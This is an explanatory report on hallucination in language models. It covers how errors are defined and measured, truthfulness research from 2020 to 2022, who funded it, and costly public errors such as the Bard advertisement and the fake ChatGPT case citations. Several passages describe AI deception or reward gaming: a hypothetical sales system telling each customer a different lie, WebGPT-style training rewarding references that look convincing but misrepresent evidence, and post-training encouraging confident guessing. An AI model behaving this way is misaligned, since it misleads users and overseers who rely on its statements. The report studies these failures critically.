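# Hallucination reduction in language models and the part played by commercial pressure

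## What hallucination is and how it is counted

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and since late 2022 the public has asked them an enormous number of factual questions. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. It usually reads as fluently as a correct answer, so a reader who doesn't already know the subject can't easily tell the two apart. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

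The companies that sell these models want fewer such errors. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called hallucinations one of the major barriers to wider adoption. Academics and charitable donors have also worked on the problem, and people disagree about how much their work added to what the companies would have done anyway. The answer depends partly on how far error rates fell, and that depends on what one counts.

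### False about the world, or missing from the source

The word "hallucination" covers two faults. Factuality is agreement of a model's statements with the world. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, illustrate its absence with a question about the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature: a model that names Haruki Murakami is wrong, because Jon Fosse won. Groundedness is support for a model's statements in the documents that the user supplies or the model cites. Their example is an invented news story in which a company's quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion misses analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. A summary in which the company beats expectations contradicts the story, and anyone with both texts can catch the error without knowing a thing about the company. (Some authors, including those of *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), prefer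 the word "faithfulness" for this second property.)

A reply can be a hallucination in one sense and not in the other. Suppose a user supplies a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true but contradicts the passage. Liu and colleagues observe that a researcher who studies summaries might call it a hallucination, while one who studies general question answering might not. The groundedness sense is older. The term came into use in machine translation, for output unrelated to the source sentence, and then in summarisation, where even a true statement counted as a hallucination if the document did not support it. As models grew more capable, the meaning widened to include factual errors.

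Groundedness matters again now that chatbots cite web pages. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) required models to cite a source for each factual claim, and it checked the claims against the full text of those sources. Models often cited a real and suitable source for something it did not contain, an error that would be missed by checking only that the source exists. In one case, a model claimed that a test called SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge and cited the real SimpleQA paper, which requires answers that do not change over time.

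Researchers haven't settled whether an error must be confident to count as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. Kim and colleagues would reserve the word for confident errors, since those give the reader no cue to check. Under that definition, the answer "I don't know" may be unhelpful but is not a hallucination.

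### How a model comes to answer

In pretraining, the first of two main stages of training, developers adjust a model's internal numbers until it predicts the next word well across a vast body of text. The sentences in that text are not labelled true or false. Spelling mistakes nearly vanish with enough data because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday cannot be worked out from patterns. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the Kalai paper for general readers, compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs with enough labelled photographs, but it cannot learn to work out each animal's date of birth from any number of them.

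In the second stage, post-training, developers tune the model towards the behaviour they want. One central method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Judges can prefer a false answer, especially when they have no time to look things up. Post-training can also make a model more likely to guess, because most of the tests that developers try to do well on give no credit for admitting ignorance.

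A developer can also give the model retrieval, which fetches documents, often by web search, for it to use when it answers. A closed-book test withholds these documents, so the model must answer from what it learned in training. A hallucination figure is hard to interpret without knowing which condition it describes, because retrieval can change the result greatly. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, the company's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly without the web, while Fan and colleagues report 95.1% with web search.

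When a model can't find an answer in memory or through search, it can abstain, which means declining to answer or replying that it does not know. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, treats this as the ideal response to uncertainty. The drawback is that a model could avoid all hallucination by abstaining from every question, which would make it useless.

To abstain at the right moments, a model must be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain. Wei and colleagues asked language models to state their confidence as a percentage and found that the models consistently overstated it. They also put each question to a model 100 times and measured how often its most common answer came up. For the best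 calibrated model, OpenAI's o1-preview, that frequency roughly matched the chance that the answer was right. The model's behaviour therefore gave a usable signal of reliability even where its stated confidence was too high. Post-training can weaken that signal. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training.

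### One set of answers, two rankings

SimpleQA grades each reply as right, wrong or not attempted. OpenAI published results on it for two small reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering): gpt-5-thinking-mini and its predecessor, o4-mini. Neither had web access. Out of every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 right and 26 wrong and abstained on 52, while o4-mini got 24 right and 75 wrong and abstained on one. Four common measures follow, using R for right, W for wrong and A for abstained.

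| Measure | Formula | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | R / (R + W + A) | 22% | 24% |
| Share wrong | W / (R + W + A) | 26% | 75% |
| Net score | 100 × (R − W) / (R + W + A) | −4 | −51 |
| Wrong answers among all not right | W / (W + A) | 26/78, about 33% | 75/76, about 99% |

The older model, o4-mini, is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but far worse on the other three measures. A user who switches to the newer model gets two fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions.

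Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *p* points, the two models tie when 22 − 26*p* = 24 − 75*p*, which gives *p* = 2/49, or about 0.04. So o4-mini is better only if a wrong answer does less than about a twenty-fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true in a pub quiz, but it isn't in a law firm. The net score in the table sets *p* at 1. Wei and colleagues also consider a penalty of 9, under which a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of the answers it attempts are right, and none of the models they tested in 2024 did so.

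The label "hallucination rate" adds to the confusion because it is used for two different measures. In the OpenAI system card, it means the share of questions answered wrongly, which is 26% for one model and 75% for the other. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis uses it for the measure in the last row of the table, which divides wrong answers by all answers that were not correct, including abstentions and partly correct answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) defined this measure, the Omniscience hallucination rate, in *AA-Omniscience* for a closed-book test of 6,000 questions. Applied to the same SimpleQA results, it gives 33% and 99%.

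Each of these measures can mislead on its own. A model that abstained from every question would have a net score of zero, and Jackson and colleagues concede that this would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested. The Omniscience hallucination rate leaves out right answers, so a low rate shows restraint but does not measure how much a model knows. In the standings of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a version of the test launched in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on both accuracy, at 79%, and net score, at 67. Those figures imply that it answered about 12% of questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came third at 8%.

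### Questions, claims and whole responses

Each SimpleQA question asks for one fact. An ordinary chatbot response contains several, so researchers can count errors by claim or by response. The claim-level error rate is the share of checked claims that are false. The response-level rate is the share of responses with at least one error of a given seriousness. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the GPT-5 system card, gives both rates for prompts typical of real ChatGPT use.

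| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

o3 has a marginally lower error rate than GPT-4o when errors are counted per claim, but a higher one when they are counted per response. This is partly because o3 makes more claims per response. The chart implies an average of roughly 8.8, against 7.8 for GPT-4o, and each extra claim is another chance for error. The per-claim figures also include minor errors, while the per-response figures count only major ones. The choice of unit changes the reported improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, which cut errors by 65% per claim and 78% per response.

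The last column matters because a model can reduce its errors simply by making fewer claims. The model gpt-5-main made fewer errors than GPT-4o, but it also made fewer correct claims per reply.

Another language model, with web access, did the grading. OpenAI had people check its verdicts, and they agreed with 75% of them. When the company reviewed the disagreements, it tended to side with the grader. Still, a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with error rates between 4.5% and 12.9%, so the ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact rates.

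Claim-level hallucination rates from two different tests can differ greatly and both be correct. Fan and colleagues found that about 30% of claims failed for their strongest configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search. They chose hard questions on law, medicine and research, ran each conversation over several turns, and failed a claim if either the reference or the content attributed to it did not hold up. For programming questions, they judged each response as a whole instead of by claim, because code seldom comes with citations.

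### What other funding adds

Reducing factual errors was one of OpenAI's stated aims in training GPT-5. If customers already pay for accuracy, the value of other funding depends on its counterfactual contribution, meaning the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a charity pays for a test of factual accuracy and every company adopts it. If one of those companies would have built an equally good test six months later, the charity only made such a test available six months sooner. Its contribution was much larger if no company would ever have published one. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the work, so the evidence has to come from who else was working on the problem, how soon they solved it, and what they stood to gain.

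Economic theory gives reasons both to expect companies to reduce hallucination and to doubt that they will do enough. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) starts from the accepted view that markets give companies reason to make products safe, then lists the exceptions: companies invest too little when customers cannot tell how often a product fails, or when the harm falls on people who never bought it. Hallucination fits both exceptions to some degree. Customers often ask questions because they don't know the answers, so they cannot spot every false one, and a chatbot's false accusation hurts the person it names, who may not be a customer. Tim Sanders, an executive fellow at Harvard Business School, put the sceptical case in Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025): "Accuracy costs money. Being helpful drives adoption." On the other side, Delaney, Guest and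 Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, warn that funders who ignore what companies are likely to do may waste money duplicating their work.

Four kinds of work went into reducing hallucination. Companies do and fund commercial product work, such as training GPT-5 to browse the web effectively, to improve their products. Academics work to gain knowledge and publish, mostly with university and public research money. Safety-motivated researchers inside companies work chiefly to reduce risks from advanced AI, although their employers pay their salaries. Safety-motivated researchers outside companies have the same aim, and donors fund their work.

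The record needs separate entries for why research was done and who paid for it, because neither can be inferred from the other. Three of the Kalai paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, at Georgia Tech, had support from the US National Science Foundation and a Simons Investigator award, but none of this shows why any of them took up the problem. Human-feedback training is even harder to classify because it began as a safety technique, as Delaney and colleagues note, and also made models more helpful to customers. Recording only the payer would attribute all work done on a company's payroll to the market, which assumes an answer to the question of whether commercial pressure motivated it. Recording only the motive would count research that no donor paid for as support for the case for donations.

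The two entries also inform different decisions. A donor wants to know whether someone else would have paid, while a researcher considering a job at an AI company wants to know whether the person hired in her place would have done the same work. Stated motives also need some checking, because companies gain from a reputation for safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes how they can present general gains in capability as progress on safety.

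## 2020 to 2022: truthfulness as a safety research problem

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, could write fluent paragraphs on almost any subject but got many facts wrong. Hundreds of organisations were soon using it, so its errors already mattered commercially. Some of the people who studied those errors most closely had another reason to care, because they worked on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and worried about future systems far more capable than GPT-3. A model that asserts a falsehood when it could have given the truth shows a small alignment failure, which researchers could study without waiting for a dangerous system to exist.

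### When better imitation makes answers worse

A model may give a false answer because it has learned too little. When asked to multiply 1241 by 123, GPT-3 answered 14812 (the product is 152,643), and a bigger or better-trained model should make fewer errors like that. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) examines errors that a bigger model might make more often. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, and people often write that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, so a model that predicts human text well will tend to repeat the superstition. The paper calls false statements that the training text makes likely "imitative falsehoods".

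TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Researchers wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people would get wrong because of a mistaken belief. They tried an initial batch on the largest version of GPT-3 and threw out the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. After seeing which questions the model got wrong, they wrote 380 more without testing them. Because they designed the test to expose a weakness, a score on it doesn't estimate how often a model errs in ordinary use.

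Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" passed. They judged separately whether each answer was informative. Model sizes here are in parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| Who answered | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37% | 14% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 32% | 19% |
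| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 24% | 19% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20% | 18% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, with a "helpful" prompt | 58% | 21% |
| A person with internet access | 94% | 87% |

The 58% was the best result of any model tested, but most of the gain over 20% came from declining to answer. The "helpful" prompt, a set of instructions placed before the question, told the model to reply "I have no comment" when unsure. The prompt raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by only three percentage points. The comparison with people also needs care because the human figure comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions and could look things up, while the models could not.

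Larger models were less truthful in all three GPT families in the study, partly because the small models gave vaguer answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative hardly changed with size, but the share that were informative and false rose from about 59% for the smallest GPT-3 to 79% for the largest. Informative but false answers are the most likely to mislead a reader.

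Lin and colleagues tested whether the large models scored worse because the questions were oddly worded. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form, and the larger models did better than the small ones on these new questions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores. Truthfulness also declined with size in GPT-Neo/J, a family of models that they had not used to select the questions. Its largest model was truthful on 27% of the original questions and its smallest on 44%. These results make imitation the most plausible explanation, although they don't rule out every other weakness in the large models.

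The decline with size did not hold for the next models. In an appendix added after the first release, Lin and colleagues reported results for newer systems from OpenAI, Anthropic (an AI company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021) and DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the largest models from all three companies improved with size, but very slowly. A straight-line projection predicted that an OpenAI model with 10^20 parameters, hundreds of millions of times the size of GPT-3, would score only 48%, against 95% for people. Lin and colleagues expected faster progress and cautioned against reading much into three data points per model.

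The developers had changed more than size. DeepMind had filtered its training text more heavily for high-quality sources, OpenAI had trained on human feedback, and Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that last step, Anthropic's model still scored worse as it grew. So the claim that larger models are less truthful soon stopped holding, but the narrower claim that imitating web text does not by itself produce truthful answers still held. In the original paper, Lin and colleagues had recommended training towards goals other than imitation. Evans later released a revised multiple-choice version of the test.

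### Negligent falsehoods

TruthfulQA counted false statements but did not settle how many should be tolerated, or who should decide. Evans took up these questions the following month in *Truthful AI*, written with a larger group, most of them at the University of Oxford (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021). The group was less concerned with GPT-3's mistakes than with later systems that would choose their words for effect. A sales system, for example, might learn to say whatever leads to a sale, and tell a different lie to each of a million customers.

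Evans and colleagues looked for a standard that an outsider could check. Penalising false statements that do damage would require tracing the damage back to a statement, which takes a lot of work, and some victims never discover the deception. Requiring honesty, meaning that a system says only what it believes, would require some way of reading a machine's beliefs. It would also leave a loophole, because training that rewards false statements may produce a system that really does believe them. The researchers therefore proposed judging statements by whether they are true, regardless of what the system believes.

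No system can be right every time, so they relaxed this to a ban on negligent falsehoods, which are statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The mirror superstition would qualify because it is widely known to be false, but a scientific finding that every good source accepted would not, even if later research overturned it.

*Truthful AI* proposed institutions to apply the standard. Adjudication bodies would rule on statements that someone had challenged, and certification bodies would assess whether whole systems were robustly truthful, before and after release. Industry could set these bodies up or governments could require them, and the minimum standard could rise as the technology improved. The paper argued that it was reasonable to hold machines to stricter rules than people. Laws against lying often depend on an intent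 to deceive, which is hard to establish for a machine, and software cannot be held personally liable for lies as a company's employees can. Software is also cheaper to monitor than people.

Evans and colleagues recognized that whoever controlled the judging of truthfulness would have power over what AI systems may say. They warned that political interests could capture the process for censorship or propaganda, or that official versions of the truth could become fixed and go uncorrected. To limit these risks, they wanted the rules to catch only egregious untruths, leave systems free to propose unconventional theories, and avoid tying adjudicators closely to precedent. They also thought it "perhaps inevitable" that some kind of laws or norms would come. They argued for starting early because the first standards might last for decades, and careful work could influence which ones society adopted.

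Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher who co-wrote TruthfulQA, turned the same standard into an engineering goal. In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022), he proposed building language models that are as useful as the best of their time and rarely state negligent falsehoods. He argued that this problem has a similar structure to aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Both require very low failure rates, and in both, a person who simply rates the output will eventually approve something wrong because it looks right. Researchers who solved these problems for truthfulness would gain methods and practical experience to use when the stakes were higher. He also expected truthful models to benefit society directly, but called those benefits "somewhat speculative".

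Limiting the project to negligent falsehoods kept it focused on alignment. A model that asserts a claim it could have recognised as doubtful has failed to do what its users want. If the model only lacks a piece of information, the problem is one of ability, and supplying more facts will fix it. Hilton admitted that the two cases are hard to tell apart in practice and accepted working on falsehoods that were plausibly negligent.

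Hilton gave a rough target for a text assistant a few years away. In ordinary use, no more than 0.1% of its unhedged claims should be negligent falsehoods, and 90% of AI researchers with no special knowledge of the system should be unable to get one out of it within ten exchanges. At a 0.1% rate, an assistant that made eight unhedged claims per answer would produce a negligent falsehood in roughly one answer in 125. OpenAI's later error rates for GPT-5 are not directly comparable, because they count every factual error, including those the model could not have avoided. Hilton thought reaching the target would take a lot of work but no fundamental insight. He acknowledged that companies might do similar work anyway, and critics later pressed him on this, but he doubted that anyone outside the alignment community would soon take up negligent falsehoods in particular.

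### Looking things up and quoting them

Hilton wrote his proposal partly to explain *WebGPT*, a paper by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues that OpenAI had published in December 2021. People usually can't tell whether an answer to an unfamiliar question is true, which is a practical obstacle to training models on human judgements. *WebGPT* got around this by having the model supply quotations from the web, so that a judge needed only to check the answer against them.

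WebGPT gave GPT-3 a text-only browser. At each step, the model received a written summary of its situation, including the question and part of the current page, and replied with a command. It could search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back, or quote an extract, which was saved with the page's title and domain name. When the model chose to finish or reached a limit, it received the question and its saved extracts and used them to write an answer.

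GPT-3 could not initially use such a browser, so OpenAI began by training it to imitate people. Contractors used the same tool to answer questions, mostly from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. OpenAI collected about 6,000 of these demonstrations and trained the model to issue the same commands. However, imitation alone is unlikely to produce answers much better than the contractors' own.

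The next step was a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Contractors compared pairs of answers, each with its references, and OpenAI trained the reward model on about 16,000 of their verdicts. For each answer it produces a score *r*, scaled so that the difference between two scores gives the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>))

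Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%.

OpenAI then used the scores to select answers. The browsing model answered each question 64 times, and OpenAI kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. Judges preferred this answer to a single answer from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model, a more elaborate method, produced the preferred answer in only 58% of such comparisons, and it added little when combined with the choice among 64. Nakano and colleagues suggest that repeated attempts helped because the web is unpredictable, so the system benefited from visiting many more sites and then judging which had been useful.

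The best WebGPT model won 56% of comparisons against the contractors' own answers. It won 69% against the highest-voted Reddit answers, with its references removed for fairness. These figures measure preference, because judges weighed coherence and usefulness as well as accuracy. On TruthfulQA, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. The 54% is more impressive, since GPT-3 reached no more than 24% with any prompt that Lin and colleagues tried. WebGPT also attempted almost every question, whereas GPT-3 with the "helpful" prompt declined to comment on about half of them. WebGPT's 54% was still far below the human score of 87%.

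Browsing also introduced new errors. When asked about the power of wishes, WebGPT found an unreliable page and answered that thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues warned that their training rewarded a model for picking references that judges would find convincing, even if these did not fairly represent the evidence. Citations also made the answers look more authoritative, so users might rely on them too much. Contractors struggled to spot subtle hallucinations, so the researchers did not measure hallucination directly. They inferred an improvement from earlier research on retrieval and from how well WebGPT performed against the contractors.

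Other companies were connecting language models to search engines in the same period, and Facebook published first. *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (Komeili, Shuster and Weston, July 2021) described a chatbot that writes a search query, reads the results and then replies. The researchers wanted it to talk about current sport and newly released films, and to invent fewer facts. People who chatted with it marked 5.3% of its replies as factually incorrect, against 7.1% for a version without search. The difference, about 14 replies in roughly 760, is small enough that chance could explain it. The gains in how knowledgeable and engaging people found the chatbot were much larger. People marked 81% of its replies as engaging, against 70% without search.

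Google's LaMDA followed in January 2022 (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022). The model drafted a reply, looked up the claims in it and rewrote it. In one conversation, it drafted a claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, who was active decades before her first solo exhibitions. After two searches turned up no support, it dropped the claim and instead mentioned her training in Japanese flower arrangement, with a link. The model learned to do this from crowdworkers who researched and corrected its statements by hand. Known sources supported 73.2% of its replies that made claims about the world. Larger models without this training also improved on this measure, but remained well below people with the same search tools.

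DeepMind's GopherCite showed users the passage supporting its answer, whereas LaMDA gave them a link and left them to find it. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) constrained the model to quote only text that appeared in the source. As at OpenAI, a reward model trained on human preferences chose among many candidate answers. Raters found the answer plausible and the quotation sufficient to support it for 80% of a set of factual questions, close to the 83.5% for reference answers prepared by people. For questions that called for an explanation, the figure was 67%.

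GopherCite also used the reward model to abstain, replying "I don't know" if the best candidate scored below a threshold. Attempting only 70% of the questions raised its success rate on those it answered to about 90% for the factual set and 80% for the explanations. An operator could move the threshold depending on how serious an error would be. This was an early demonstration that a company could choose the balance between answering and abstaining without retraining the model.

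WebGPT improved greatly on TruthfulQA, but GopherCite showed no improvement, probably because the two projects treated their sources differently. OpenAI told its contractors to favour trustworthy references, and Nakano and colleagues credited part of their result to this. DeepMind trained GopherCite to ground its answers in sources, whereas TruthfulQA tests whether answers are factually correct. It gave the model whatever Google returned and asked raters only whether the quotation supported the answer, so an accurate quotation from a page about a fictional world could pass.

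### Human feedback and a model's own doubts

OpenAI was also using human feedback on models without a browser, and this work reached its customers sooner. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to do what users asked. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to sample requests, many of them from OpenAI's customers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for each request, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. People preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

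On tasks where the output should contain only information from the user's text, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This is the best-known early figure for a reduction in hallucination, but it covers only groundedness. Ouyang and colleagues give two examples of tasks that require it, summarising and answering questions from a supplied text, and these accounted for only about 7% of customers' requests. InstructGPT had also been through all three training steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one of them.

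The evidence on factuality was weaker. According to the paper's introduction, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers to TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. The results section describes the improvements as "small but significant", and the smallest model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. The instructions to contractors also conflicted. During training, they were to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness when the two clashed, and truthfulness came first only in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues left the harder decisions about that trade-off to later work.

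They took their definition of a well-behaved model from Anthropic. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) had proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and found that a simple prompt made models noticeably better at choosing responses that met those criteria. The prompt reduced large models' performance on other tasks little or not at all. Anthropic then also trained models with human feedback. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), this training improved honesty but was "just scratching the surface of that problem", and other methods might work better.

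One such method would be to use a model's own information about what it knows. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Anthropic's researchers asked models to answer a question and then estimate the probability that the answer was correct. The estimates were well calibrated across a range of tasks, and they improved when the model first saw several of its own attempts at the question. The researchers also trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they would know the answer. This worked well on familiar kinds of question and partly on new ones, where the estimates were less well calibrated.

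If these results held in general, a developer could train a model to admit ignorance by making it act on a signal it already had. But what a model reports about its knowledge can contradict its answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but claimed ignorance when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?" In another example, the model admitted ignorance when asked a question directly, but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. Further training made its behaviour consistent in both cases.

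### Who did the work and who paid

Nearly all of these projects came from companies, and the companies gave quite different reasons for them.

| Work | Authors' employers | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Komeili and colleagues, July 2021 | Facebook | Conversation with current knowledge and fewer invented facts |
| Lin and colleagues, September 2021 | University of Oxford; OpenAI | Measuring truthfulness, to prevent deception and allow uses such as medical advice |
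| Evans and colleagues, October 2021 | University of Oxford; OpenAI | Standards for AI statements, partly to reduce the risk of catastrophe |
| Nakano and colleagues, December 2021 | OpenAI | Better long answers; for Hilton, practice for aligning AGI |
| Thoppilan and colleagues, January 2022 | Google | Safe conversation with claims that users can trace to a source |
| Ouyang and colleagues, March 2022 | OpenAI, alignment team | Models that act as their users intend |
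| Menick and colleagues, March 2022 | DeepMind | Answers that users and raters can check |
| *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, July 2022 | Anthropic | Groundwork for more honest models |

Whether WebGPT counts as safety research or product research depends on which source one reads. The paper opens with the observation that systems like it could become one of the main ways people learn about the world, which would interest a product team as much as a safety team. Hilton's later proposal states the safety motive explicitly. The paper's acknowledgements support that motive, which would otherwise deserve some suspicion because it was stated afterwards. They credit Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, both alignment researchers, with suggesting the project, and Dario Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, with suggesting work on factual inaccuracy in language models. OpenAI paid for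 the work, and at least part of the idea came from people concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

InstructGPT shows why human-feedback training is hard to classify. An alignment team built the model and described it as alignment research, but the team also trained it on customers' requests and had contractors record whether each output was suitable for a customer assistant. Readers cannot tell from the paper which purpose persuaded OpenAI to fund the work.

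Outside funding is somewhat easier to identify for the Oxford papers. Evans, Lin and most of *Truthful AI*'s authors worked at the university, several of them at its Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for research on large-scale risks. TruthfulQA's acknowledgements thank OpenAI for access to its models and name no donor. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder of AI safety research, included truthful and honest AI among the research directions in its October 2021 call for alignment proposals. The call came a month after TruthfulQA, so it cannot have prompted that paper.

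The small size of the group matters as much as the funding. Hilton worked on TruthfulQA, WebGPT and InstructGPT. William Saunders, who co-wrote *Truthful AI*, helped write WebGPT's code, and Evans records that Lin later went to OpenAI. Ideas could therefore move from a university paper to a company's models within months, so it is difficult to credit either side with the whole result. The Facebook and Google projects show that companies had other reasons to connect models to search. The safety-motivated researchers' more distinctive contribution was to make truthfulness itself the target and to provide a test and a standard for it.

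Hilton spent the first half of 2022 working on a chat version of WebGPT. When he left OpenAI, he handed the project to John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, and it became a forerunner of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022.

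## 2022 to 2024: public errors, paying customers and answers drawn from search

ChatGPT invented facts from its first day, as OpenAI's launch announcement warned it would, but it gained an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Two weeks before that launch, Meta had released Galactica, a language model for science trained on material that included 48 million scientific papers. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days, following an outcry over output that sounded plausible but was false and sometimes offensive. VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) compares the two launches.

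Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training text, and she blamed the public's reaction on expectations. Meta had advertised a system that could summarise academic literature and write encyclopedia articles, and people judged it as a finished product. Meta at first released its next model, Llama, only to researchers who filled in a form. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief scientist, attributed this precaution to the reaction to Galactica. Meta had responded to the embarrassment partly by restricting access, which does not make a model more accurate.

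### What the errors cost, and who paid

Google announced Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, on 6 February 2023. In an advertisement, Bard answered a question about discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope that might interest a nine-year-old. It said the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but another telescope had done so in 2004. On 8 February, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value as its shares fell by up to 9% during the day. *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, by Coulter and Bensinger, reported the fall for Reuters, which had been the first to point out the mistake.

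The $100 billion loss can't be attributed to the wrong answer alone, because Google also held a disappointing launch event that morning. Google gave no details of how or when Bard would become part of its search engine, and Microsoft had presented a version of Bing with ChatGPT's functions the day before. Investors feared that Google was falling behind, and nobody can separate the effect of that fear from the effect of the error. One analyst told Coulter and Bensinger that Google made the mistake because it rushed its announcement to catch up. If he was right, competition contributed to the error as well as to investors' reaction.

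The costs in the best-known court case were much smaller, and the company that made the model paid none of them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, the passenger's lawyers submitted a brief citing cases invented by ChatGPT. On 22 June 2023, a federal judge in New York ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. They also had to write to each judge the brief had falsely named as the author of one of six nonexistent opinions. The penalty was mainly for what the lawyers did after submitting the brief. The judge would not have sanctioned them if they had admitted the problem at once, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Judge Castel Sanctions Lawyers Who Submitted Fake Cases Generated by ChatGPT*.

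The case changed the market for legal software by showing lawyers that they could be punished for a model's errors. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of legal research tools, counted more than 25 federal judges who had ordered lawyers by May 2024 to disclose or limit their use of AI. The bar associations of New York, California and Florida also published guidance.

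In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a British Columbia tribunal made the airline pay for its chatbot's error. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death when a chatbot on the airline's website suggested that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare retroactively, which Air Canada did not allow. In February 2024, the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and awarded him $650.88 in damages, as CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* reported. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, a long-established legal ground that resembles the standard Evans and colleagues had proposed for AI systems in 2021.

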